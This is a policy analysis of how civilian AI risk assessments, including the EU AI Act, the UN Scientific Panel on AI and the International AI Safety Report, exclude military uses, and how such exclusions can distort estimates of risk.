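# What Civilian AI Assessments Miss When They Exclude Military Uses

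## Where civilian AI assessments leave out military uses

Legislatures pass laws that sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how dangerous they are, the United Nations has appointed a scientific panel on AI, and international teams of researchers publish reports on the harms it might cause. Many of these documents exclude military uses of AI in a sentence or two that readers can easily miss.

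A *civilian assessment* is a report, law or review that judges a technology's risks for society at large and is not run by a defence ministry. A *military exclusion* is a statement in a law, mandate or method that such an assessment does not cover military uses. An assessment's *risk picture* is the list of possible harms that readers take away from it, with some idea of how likely and how large each one is.

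A risk assessment can leave out military uses and still be accurate. The omission doesn't matter in a study of AI in hospitals, but it might matter a good deal in a study of the risks of AI in general. Its effect depends on how large the omitted part is, whether it changes the estimates for the rest, whether anyone else assesses it, and whether readers know it is missing. Opinions on the practice differ accordingly. Some people defend the exclusion, some want to end it, and others would keep military and civilian assessments separate but have them share evidence.

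### One technology, two sets of users

The four questions are awkward for AI because so much of it is *dual use*, meaning that the same technology can serve civilian and military purposes. The term is standard in export control. The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), which governs what firms may sell abroad, defines dual-use items as those that "can be used for both civil and military purposes" and expressly includes software.

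The AI systems that have drawn the most official attention in recent years are dual use, meaning that the same system can serve civilian and military purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) counts a model as a *general-purpose AI model* if it can do many different kinds of task, either as it stands or with some adaptation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the most familiar example. A model still counts after somebody adapts it to a narrower job, so if an army tunes a commercial language model to summarise intelligence reports, the result is still a general-purpose AI model.

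*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, reports that in 2026 the Pentagon was in open dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits the company wanted to put on military uses of its systems. The study also notes that most debate about military AI has concerned *autonomous weapon systems*, which SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, describes as weapons that, "once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention". Fully autonomous lethal weapons are only an edge case among the military uses of AI, so a scope clause that mentions only them leaves out many other military uses.

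Exclusions also differ in who decides on them. Legislators can write one into a law. A body that commissions an assessment can write one into the mandate, in which case the authors have no say. Or the authors can leave military uses out as a choice of method. Undoing the exclusion takes an amendment in the first case, a new mandate in the second, and only a decision by whoever writes the next edition in the third.

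### Exclusion by law: the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI systems and models adopted in 2024, contains the military exclusion. Under this paragraph, the regulation "does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect member states' competences over national security. The Act also does not apply to AI systems to the extent that somebody markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It makes no difference whether anyone has modified the system first, or what kind of organisation is involved.

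The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its owner, so a private contractor that runs a targeting tool for an army falls outside the Act just as the army does. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion by keeping systems with both a military and a civilian purpose inside the Act. Lawmakers justified the exclusion in Recital 24, part of the explanatory text before the articles, by citing the EU treaties and public international law.

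Negotiators settled the final form of the clause in the last stages of the trilogue, the closed talks in which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a text, according to a post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law. The Parliament and the Council have since amended the Act, on 8 July 2026, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation meant to simplify how the rules take effect. This report gives the 2024 wording of the exclusion.

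Bengio distinguishes an AI *model* from the AI *system* that a developer builds around it. GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system. EU lawmakers use both terms in Article 2 of the AI Act. Paragraph 1, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to anyone who places AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market. The military exclusion in paragraph 3 names only AI systems. On a plain reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties for the model even when a defence ministry builds an excluded system on top of it. The text is less clear about a model that a company trains only for a ministry.

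Excluding military systems from a law has a wider effect than leaving them out of a report, because regulators then collect no evidence about them. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and report serious incidents to the authorities. Neither duty applies to excluded systems, so the officials who enforce the Act build up no record of how those systems fail. Even if a later civilian assessment is meant to cover military systems, its writers will find nothing about them in those officials' records.

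### Exclusion by mandate: the UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and it must give the Assembly an annual summary report on the state of the evidence. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others where the panel presents that report.

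The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies notes that the activities of both "are limited to the non-military domain". This limit is in a slightly odd place, a subordinate clause at the end of the preamble's first paragraph, and none of the twelve numbered paragraphs that follow repeats it. Paragraph 1, which sets the panel's task, asks for assessments of the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence" without any qualifier. Someone who read only the operative text would conclude that the panel covers all AI.

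The panel treats the preamble as binding. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explained under the heading "Scope of mandate" that, because of the Assembly's resolution, it had not addressed military applications of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, or the misuse of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. The statement is on page 45, after a separate list of topics on which the panel could not yet reach confident conclusions, such as the effects of AI on jobs. The evidence on jobs is thin, but the panel did not examine military uses at all.

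A minister's adviser who does not read the whole report may never learn that it leaves out military uses. The three-page executive summary does not mention this limit, and neither does the press release of 1 July 2026, in which the United Nations (2026) presented the document as "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". The limit does appear on the United Nations' *FAQ* page about the panel, where the organisation states that the experts will examine AI "in the non-military domain".

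The panel's members cannot lift the exclusion, but they can ask for other work, and they wrote that the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The Assembly left room to reconsider the panel's terms of reference at the 2027 high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first decided to set up the panel.

The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in the military domain covers the whole life of a military AI capability, from the stage before design through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. It applies to systems that support military operations as well as to weapons, but it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The Assembly's resolution on civilian AI, in turn, excludes military uses. Neither resolution clearly covers a harm that passes from one domain to the other, for example through a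 model that both civilian firms and armies use.

### Exclusion by choice: what researchers leave out themselves

Authors also exclude military uses even when no statute or mandate requires them to. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a large group of experts in writing *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report, published in November 2026, sorts the risks of the most advanced AI into five areas, from crime and misuse to catastrophe, and assesses how well 24 countries have prepared to govern them.

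The report's scope page describes military applications as carrying their own risks and being "an important part of AI safety governance", but excludes them "in keeping with its research focus" and limits the report to large-scale applications outside military settings. This explains little, since the choice of focus is what needs explaining. The disclosure is still better than the UN panel's, because it comes before the executive summary and acknowledges that the omitted subject is important. Because of the exclusion, a government could do well on all 22 indicators in the country assessments while having no rules for its own armed forces' use of AI.

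The International AI Safety Report's exclusion of military uses has changed from one edition to the next. The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Governments nominated an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content, including its scope.

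The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, does not cover "narrow" AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones. In explaining this choice, it notes that armed forces also use narrow AI, for example in lethal autonomous weapons, which it calls "a very small subset of the application of AI to militaries". It then states, "Such topics are covered in other fora and are outside the scope". The full edition, published under Bengio's name in January 2025, keeps that sentence almost word for word, drops the remark about the small subset, and adds that the scope of any future edition is still undecided.

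The sentence is ambiguous, and the paragraph around it supports two readings. Because that paragraph is about narrow AI, the sentence may exclude only the specialised military systems described there. A general-purpose model that helps staff officers draft a plan of attack would then remain within the report's scope. But "such topics" could also mean military uses of every kind, which would exclude the planning model too. The 2025 report also deleted the remark about the small subset, which was the one hint that autonomous weapons are a minor part of military AI, so a newcomer could easily conclude that they are most of it.

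When the interim edition referred readers to "other fora" in May 2024, only the discussion of autonomous weapons was well established. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Certain Conventional Weapons Convention, a treaty of 1981, and SIPRI reports that a group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017. Those talks concern the lethal weapons themselves. Broader military uses of AI came onto the diplomatic agenda later, and policymakers have paid them increasing attention only since 2023.

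The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, does not mention military uses in its scope statement, table of contents or introduction. After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and listed those topics in a footnote. The stated aim was to complement assessments with wider concerns, such as human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, including the UN panel's assessment. This did not refer military questions to the panel, which Bengio has co-chaired since March 2026 and which could not accept them.

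The 2026 edition does discuss governments and weapons in places. Its executive summary mentions state-associated attackers who use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, and one section covers biological and chemical weapons. These passages treat AI as a help to malicious actors. It is unclear from the scope statement whether a government's own, lawful use of language models in war was considered and excluded, or never considered.

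## The case for keeping military uses out

People who leave military uses out of an assessment sometimes explain why, but seldom where most readers would look. EU lawmakers put their reasons in a recital, and a group of researchers put theirs in a methods section. The diplomats who wrote the UN panel's mandate gave no reason in its text, so their reasons have to be inferred from changes between drafts and from states' votes on other resolutions.

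### Governments have kept defence for themselves

The European Union has only the powers that its member states have given it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each state. An EU law that told an army how to test its targeting software would therefore invite a challenge in court. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, suggest that the European Commission, which drafted the AI Act, wanted to avoid such a challenge.

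In Recital 24 of the AI Act, the European Union's legislators also justified excluding military systems by citing the treaty's separate chapter on defence policy. Because states conduct that policy under public international law, the legislators called international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. But they tried to stop the exclusion from spreading. If a police force takes over a system that an army developed, the Act applies from then on, and the police must make sure the system complies. The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian system.

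The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, weakened the treaty argument in 2020. Campaigners, including the French group La Quadrature du Net, had challenged national rules under which telecommunications firms stored customers' data for security purposes. The judges held that a national-security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) built on this judgment in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper it wrote during the negotiations. ECNL argued that the Act sets minimum product rules, so that systems are accurate and secure and work as specified, and leaves security policy to the states.

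The Commission's proposal left out only systems for exclusively military purposes, and the Slovenian presidency of the Council then added national security. If the treaty required an exclusion for national security, the Commission would presumably have included one in its draft, although its lawyers may have thought the limit too obvious to write down.

The judgment weakens the case for exempting companies that sell AI to a ministry more than the case for exempting what soldiers do with it. It concerned duties on private firms, so it is only a distant precedent for rules on soldiers' use. It also concerned national security, whereas the military exclusion can rest on the defence chapter. The treaty probably allowed a narrower exclusion than the one lawmakers chose, but it gave them good grounds for some exclusion.

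The legal argument also applies only to lawmaking. Article 4(2) limits what the Union may require of its member states, but it doesn't prevent a scientific panel or EU-funded researchers from describing what military AI might do.

The Union drew a similar line in its research funding when the 2021 regulation on Horizon Europe, its main research programme, restricted the programme to civil applications. But the Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 names defence as one of 11 flagship sectors and aims to speed up AI for situational awareness and for command and control. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, describes this as a departure from the Union's traditional separation of military from civilian AI. A strategy does not by itself change the rules of a funding programme, but the Commission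 now promotes military AI that the Union's AI law does not cover. A defender of the exclusion could answer, with some justification, that the Union has powers over industry but none over armies.

### Weapons exist to cause harm

Under safety rules for medical devices, an injury counts as a failure, but a missile that kills enemy soldiers has worked as intended. Lawyers who apply the laws of war therefore ask different questions from product regulators: whether the attacker distinguished fighters from civilians, and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Constantino and van der Linden list the treaties that set out these rules, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 through the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 to the later protocols. All of them predate modern AI, but they govern conduct in war whatever the weapon.

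Some governments in the talks on autonomous weapons hold a version of this view, as do the EU's legislators. Bruun and colleagues report that these governments consider existing law sufficient and want the talks to clarify how it applies, not to produce a new legal instrument. The strongest form of the argument is that civilian assessors are not qualified to judge military systems. A civilian panel that scored a targeting system by civilian standards would have to count every intended death as a safety failure or decide for itself which deaths were acceptable. Specialists in machine learning or labour economics have no training for that decision, and nobody has authorised them to make it.

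Critics answer that the laws of war protect people badly in practice. Constantino and van der Linden point out that courts enforce them, if at all, years after the event, when a judgment no longer helps the victims. They add that AI makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a given act. Governments also disagree about what these laws require of the person in charge of an autonomous weapon. In the 2025 talks, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the laws already imply a duty of human control and judgment. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful guidance but not a legal requirement.

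Another difficulty is that armies use a great deal of AI that is not designed to harm anyone. When the UN secretary-general asked governments for their views on military AI, they mentioned logistics, training, peacekeeping and cyber defence as well as combat. Software that predicts when a lorry will need repair can fail in the same ways for an army and for a haulage firm, and the same standard suits both. ECNL raised a harder case, a military force that uses facial recognition and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping mission. The people it scans are mostly civilians, who have the same interest in an accurate system as travellers at an airport.

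The difference in standards also matters less for estimating harm than for judging it. Assessors can estimate how many people a faulty target list might kill without deciding whether a given strike was lawful. The argument therefore supports a separate standard for lethal force, but not the exclusion of all military uses.

### Outsiders cannot count secret rules

The clearest practical reason for keeping military uses out comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They searched for rules on general-purpose AI in places that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the United Kingdom, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. They used only official texts, not summaries, and sorted the rules into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning particular uses or capabilities, and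 reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found no rules in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence" as a finding in its own right.

This method does not work in defence, where governments often do not publish their rules and a searcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. If a defence ministry tested every language model it bought under a classified procedure, the researchers would find nothing and wrongly record that there was no rule. Schwab and colleagues therefore left out all instruments on defence and national security, saying that any count of them would be "systematically incomplete", and told readers that their findings describe only civilian governance.

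This is a much better reason than simply appealing to research focus, because it identifies the error that inclusion would cause. Governments' reluctance to comment gives it some support. According to Bruun and colleagues, 31 member states replied when the secretary-general asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons in 2024. The researchers take the gap as a sign that states have less developed positions on the wider subject.

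The best objection comes from Schwab and colleagues' own codebook, which has a separate label, "coverage uncertain", for searches that they could not finish or whose completeness they doubted. They could have applied it to defence in all twenty jurisdictions, so that anyone using the data would see an open question beside each country instead of no entry. However, they meant the label to be temporary, until further investigation or a second researcher settled the matter, and more searching cannot reveal what is in classified files.

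Civilian assessments could also have listed the defence and security rules that governments publish. Constantino and van der Linden, for example, cite a 2017 Dutch statute that requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. A list of published rules would be incomplete, but readers who know this can still use it as a minimum count.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for excluding military uses from assessments that do not count anything. For example, a report on how language models fail when they rank targets needs tests and documented cases, but not a complete inventory of military rules.

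### A civilian mandate is easier to agree on

Governments that would never let outsiders examine their weapons may accept an international body that doesn't cover military uses. Supporters of the UN panel's narrow mandate can argue that governments agreed to create the panel for this reason. The scientists who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA made a similar choice when they kept biological weapons off the agenda.

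Spain, which led the negotiations with Costa Rica, clearly valued unanimity. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) presented adoption by consensus as a sign of broad international support. Denmark, on behalf of the EU, told the Assembly that the outcome sent a strong signal to the world. Neither government publicly linked the consensus to the military exclusion, and the United Nations' press summary of the session, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports no speaker who mentioned the exclusion. The link is an inference based mainly on the drafts.

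The early negotiating texts set no explicit limit on the panel's coverage of military uses. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which pulled together the first consultations in February, does not mention military uses. Neither do the 23 operative paragraphs of the first full draft, dated 19 March, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reprinted with its comments. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a detailed summary of the next version in May, mentions no limit either. A limit first appeared in June and was later expanded.

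| Text | Date in 2025 | Wording on military uses | What the wording limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, second revision | 4 June | Recalls commitments "to be undertaken in the non-military domain" | The Global Digital Compact of 2024 |
| UN General Assembly, third revision | 24 June | "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes" | The resolution |
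| UN General Assembly, fourth revision | 17 July | "limited to the non-military domain" | The resolution and the activities of the panel and the Dialogue |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 | 26 August | Almost the same as in July | The same as in July |

Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* identified the new clause as one of the 24 June additions. Under the June wording, the panel's members might still have argued that the resolution simply did not address military AI and so left them free to discuss it. The July wording removed this argument by limiting the panel's own work.

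The drafts do not identify the governments that asked for these changes. The changes were not entirely new in substance, since governments had already limited the Global Digital Compact, where the panel originated, to the non-military domain, according to the June text. A diplomat could fairly say that the later drafts only spelled out a limit from 2024.

On 17 July Chan Valverde (2025), one of the two diplomats who led the talks, and her co-facilitator sent the fourth revision to all governments. Under a silence procedure, the text would stand unless somebody objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote more than five weeks later. By then negotiators had altered other passages, replacing a plan to negotiate a declaration on AI governance with consultations on "common understandings", but they had left the military clause almost unchanged.

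### What the vote on military AI can prove

The obvious comparison is with resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it, and another 66 states joined them. It asked for little, namely three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to every government as well as to researchers and civil society. Bruun and colleagues record how states voted:

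| Position on resolution 80/58 | Number of states | States |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 167 | Including the two sponsors |
| Against | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Abstaining | 5 | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

Supporters of the exclusion can cite this vote as good evidence, since two of the world's leading military powers opposed holding only three days of talks. The same US administration let the civilian panel through in August without asking for a vote, then opposed the military text in December. If negotiators had put military uses into the panel's mandate, some government would very likely have demanded a vote.

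A joint mandate might still have passed. The Assembly decides by majority, or by two thirds on the most important questions, and no state has a veto. On resolution 80/58, 97 per cent of the states that voted for or against were in favour. A joint mandate with similar support would have passed easily, and its sponsors would have lost only the consensus.

The two resolutions also concerned different proposals. A state might welcome talks among diplomats about military AI and still refuse to let forty independent scientists assess it, in which case the 167 votes overstate the support for a joint mandate. The votes could also understate that support, because a government that wants no new rules might vote against a new diplomatic process yet tolerate a panel that cannot make any. The vote does not show which of these groups is larger.

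The consensus also reflected less support than it appeared to. In September 2025, four weeks after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the United States rejected the Global Dialogue in a Security Council debate and then stayed away from its launch. American diplomats argued that centralised control of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. Excluding military uses did not address this objection, which was to global governance of civilian AI.

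Limiting a draft to civilian AI did not prevent a split in November 2026 either. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI passed in committee by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The military resolution a year earlier passed by a far wider margin. The United States complained that the Russian draft favoured particular technologies, while Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions had begun. None of the reported objections concerned military uses. A draft's sponsor and disputes over procedure can evidently divide the Assembly at least as sharply as weapons do.

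The remaining argument is more about cooperation than votes. The panel's secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, and the Assembly only encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute money. The secretary-general also has to consider governments' nominations when he proposes members. A resentful great power can do more harm to the panel than to a resolution, because an outvoted government can withhold money, experts and information.

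Excluding military uses also made the panel quicker to set up. Governments adopted it just over seven months after the first consultation in January 2025. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed only to keep working on rules until 2028, after Russian opposition had weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If the panel's mandate had covered military uses, that dispute could easily have delayed its first report. But speed matters most when starting a panel, so it is a weaker reason to keep the exclusion at the 2027 review, when the panel will already have members, a secretariat and published work.

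## The case that the exclusion distorts the risk picture

Even if a government has sound reasons for excluding military uses from a civilian assessment, the assessment can still mislead readers about how dangerous AI is. Critics of the exclusion seldom make this point. They write mostly about rules, and their argument applies to the assessment's picture of risk only when combined with a definition of risk that engineers developed for nuclear power stations.

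### The argument against military exceptionalism

Critics use the term *military exceptionalism* for the view that military AI is a separate domain that needs its own rules, if any. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) argues against this view. All three writers work for campaign groups, and they wrote the paper after the first talks under resolution 80/58, held in Geneva in June 2026.

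Critics of the exclusion start from the fact that armies and civilians increasingly use the same technology. Military systems often run on general-purpose models, and the firms that supply the models, cloud computing and maintenance sell to both markets. Recent events in the United States support this. The legal scholar Sullivan (2026) reports in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that in mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, as they began operations in Iran.

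Joris and her co-authors then argue that governments have already agreed on basic principles for AI in general, such as transparency, accountability and oversight, and that military AI should build on them. This premise is weakened because two of the foundations they list, the EU's AI Act and the Global Digital Compact, exclude military uses. They can serve as models for military rules but do not bind armies. Human rights law is a stronger foundation, because the Assembly recognised in resolution 80/58 that it applies to military AI. Armies also do much of their work on AI outside combat, when they collect data, fund research and sign contracts. For example, a database of faces affects the privacy of the people in it whether or not the army ever fights them.

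The critics' last premise is that separate treatment weakens scrutiny in practice. Joris and colleagues report that delegates in Geneva talked mainly about the laws of war, treated surveillance data as a neutral technical input and paid little attention to companies. The United States, Israel and most large technology firms in the military market took no active part.

*National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, published by Just Security in late 2023, makes the same complaint about American rules on the government's own use of AI. Those rules largely exempted the national security agencies, including parts of the Department of Homeland Security. In 2017 the department's inspector general had criticised five pilot programmes that monitored social media because officials had not measured whether they worked. This is only indirect evidence about armies. Because the criticism came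 years before the exemption, it shows that security agencies can neglect testing but does not show that exemptions cause the neglect.

The critics conclude from these premises that military AI should start from the same baseline as civilian AI, with special rules only where military conditions require them. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that governments should have to show that their military AI systems are legal, necessary, proportionate and independently overseen, and should no longer be able to cite "defence" as a blanket reason to avoid regulation.

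Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes the idea that military AI lacks governance. He told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". If he is right, the exclusion creates a gap in public knowledge, but not necessarily in how carefully armies test what they buy.

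Sullivan rejects the critics' conclusion for a different reason. He thinks military AI is so unlike civilian AI that rules borrowed from civilian life may fail. Competition between states rewards speed, and soldiers, civilians and taxpayers bear the consequences of errors, whereas a private firm would have to bear them itself. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but classification hides most military errors from outsiders. Sullivan points out that even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread slowly like earlier technologies, treat the military as an exception with "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis".

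Sullivan and the critics disagree about rules, but both positions count against leaving military uses out of a risk estimate. If military and civilian AI are much alike, the failures of one are evidence about the other, and assessors who ignore military failures lose that evidence. If the two are very different, nobody can infer the military risk from the civilian figures. We can't tell from either position how much accuracy an assessment loses by excluding military uses.

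### What a missing scenario does to the total

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each possible event gives a *triplet* of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

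Analysts still work with this definition. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes quantitative risk analysis as computing the probability and consequences of failure scenarios, and cites the 1981 paper for it. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives a common way to reduce the set to one figure, which is to multiply each probability by its damage and add the results. If *p* is a rate per year and *x* is a number of deaths, the sum is the expected number of deaths per year.

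Under this definition, an assessor can get every listed figure right and still get the risk wrong, because the risk depends on which scenarios are listed. Let C be the sum of annual deaths over the civilian scenarios and M the sum over the military ones. The full total is C + M, but an assessment that excludes military uses gives only C. A civilian category that causes *c* deaths a year makes up c/C of the published total and c/(C + M) of the full one. If M is positive, the published total is too low and every published share is too high.

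Kaplan and Garrick did not want analysts to rely on expected damage alone, because it can treat a rare disaster and a frequent small accident as equal. Five expected deaths a year could mean five deaths every year or 50,000 deaths once in ten thousand years. They preferred a curve that shows how likely damage is to reach each level. An exclusion that barely changes expected damage can therefore still remove the worst outcomes from the curve, which matters more for weapons than for most products.

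Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American government study of nuclear accidents, had objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and that no analysis can cover it. To address this, Kaplan and Garrick added a category called "other" for everything the analysts have not thought of. They estimated its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability based on evidence. The main evidence is that no such scenario has yet occurred, since the analysts would otherwise have listed it by name. This remedy does not suit military uses of AI, which are well known and have occurred many times. An assessor therefore cannot justify a low probability by saying they have not happened.

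Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a nuclear reactor's core might melt. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines *completeness uncertainty* as uncertainty from sources of risk outside the model. Some of these sources are unknown. Others are known, but analysts omit them because no method exists, because money is short or because they believe the contribution is negligible. A military exclusion is a known omission, although the reason for it is usually a mandate or a legal limit.

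The Commission's guidance gives an operator three options when it wants to use an incomplete model to justify a change at its plant. The operator can extend the model, narrow the change so that the missing part is irrelevant to it, or estimate an upper limit for the missing part and show that it is insignificant. For instance, if a model covers only normal operation, the operator can restrict the change to equipment that plays no role in accidents during shutdown. In each case the operator has to show that the gap does not affect the decision. The civilian AI assessments described earlier do not take this step, even when they declare their gaps.

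### An invented example

Suppose a civilian panel publishes an estimate of the deaths AI causes each year. The figures below are invented, and the percentages are rounded.

| Source of harm | Published estimate | Adding a large military line | Correcting accidents from military reports | Adding a small military line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 (40%) | 40 (16%) | 40 (31%) | 40 (38%) |
| Accidents | 30 (30%) | 30 (12%) | 60 (46%) | 30 (29%) |
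| Cyberattacks | 30 (30%) | 30 (12%) | 30 (23%) | 30 (29%) |
| Military uses | excluded | 150 (60%) | excluded | 5 (5%) |
| Total | 100 | 250 | 130 | 105 |

Adding a military line of 150 deaths a year raises the total from 100 to 250 and lowers misuse's share from 40% to 16%, although misuse kills as many people as before. The civilian categories keep their order, so a ministry that only divides money among civilian programmes could use the published table without harm. But the table would mislead a finance minister comparing AI with another hazard that kills 200 people a year, because AI ranks below that hazard on the published total and above it on the full one.

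The accidents column shows a different error. Suppose armies use the same software as hospitals and factories, and their incident reports show that it fails twice as often as the civilian records suggest. Estimated deaths from accidents then rise to 60 and the civilian total to 130, without counting any military deaths. The published 100 is therefore 23% too low as an estimate of civilian harm alone. Accidents also overtake misuse as the largest category, so even the ministry with only civilian programmes would spend its money differently.

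This correction rests on Kaplan and Garrick's method. To estimate how often a turbine shuts down at one power station, they combine general engineering knowledge, the station's own record and the record of similar stations. An army that runs a civilian model corresponds to one of those similar stations, and assessors who exclude it discard its record. They would still have to decide how similar it is. If they thought that only half the difference carried over to civilian conditions, accidents would cause 45 deaths and the civilian total would be 115. The published figure could also be too high. If well-trained military operators had accidents half as often, and this held for civilians too, the total would be 85.

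Some link of this kind is reasonable to expect. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "brittleness", the sharp drop in a model's performance when conditions differ from its training data, sometimes in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Its example is a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Researchers have also documented this weakness in academic and industrial AI. But the paper argues for a policy and does not measure failure rates, so it gives a reason to look for a link without showing how strong one would be.

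Adding a military line of 5 that has no link to the civilian figures raises the total from 100 to 105 and lowers misuse's share from 40% to 38%. Civilian estimates of AI deaths are unlikely ever to be precise enough for that difference to matter, unless the 5 represents a rare catastrophe.

### Four questions to ask of an exclusion

The columns differ in how large the missing line is and how much it affects the other lines. Its effect on readers also depends on whether they can find the figure elsewhere and whether they know to look for it. Any real exclusion therefore raises four questions: Is the omitted part large? Does it change the estimates for the rest? Does anyone else assess it? Do readers know it is missing?

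How much a hazard matters depends on the decision as well as on the number of deaths. Drouin and colleagues call a hazard significant if considering it can affect the decision, so the same 150 deaths matter to the finance minister but not to the ministry with civilian programmes. Nobody has a reliable figure for deaths from military AI. Of the 26 military systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list, 14 were in deployment by 2024, but the number of systems is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Sullivan reports that AI tools enabled the Israeli army to identify 100 targets a day in Gaza, where it had previously identified 50 a year, and that the tools' accuracy is unknown and disputed. Some critics add that the focus on weapons of mass destruction draws attention away from this kind of targeting.

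The size of the distortion also depends on what assessors count. AI-guided weapons might kill fewer people than the weapons they replace, in which case including military uses would lower the published total. Many readers would object to adding soldiers killed in lawful combat to patients killed by faulty software. Kaplan and Garrick allow for this, since the damage in a triplet can have several dimensions, such as lives and property. An assessor could list civilian and combatant deaths separately and let readers decide how to weigh them.

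Whether excluding military uses distorts an assessment of civilian risk depends on how closely the two are connected. Reactor analysts can add the risk from fires to the risk from earthquakes because, as Drouin and colleagues explain, they treat the hazards as independent. Yet their list of hazards to a civilian reactor includes an accident at a nearby military facility, which could release toxic gas or set off an explosion. Military AI can also harm civilians in several ways, for instance when police adopt a military system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that governments seeking a military advantage may restrict what civilian researchers publish and where they travel.

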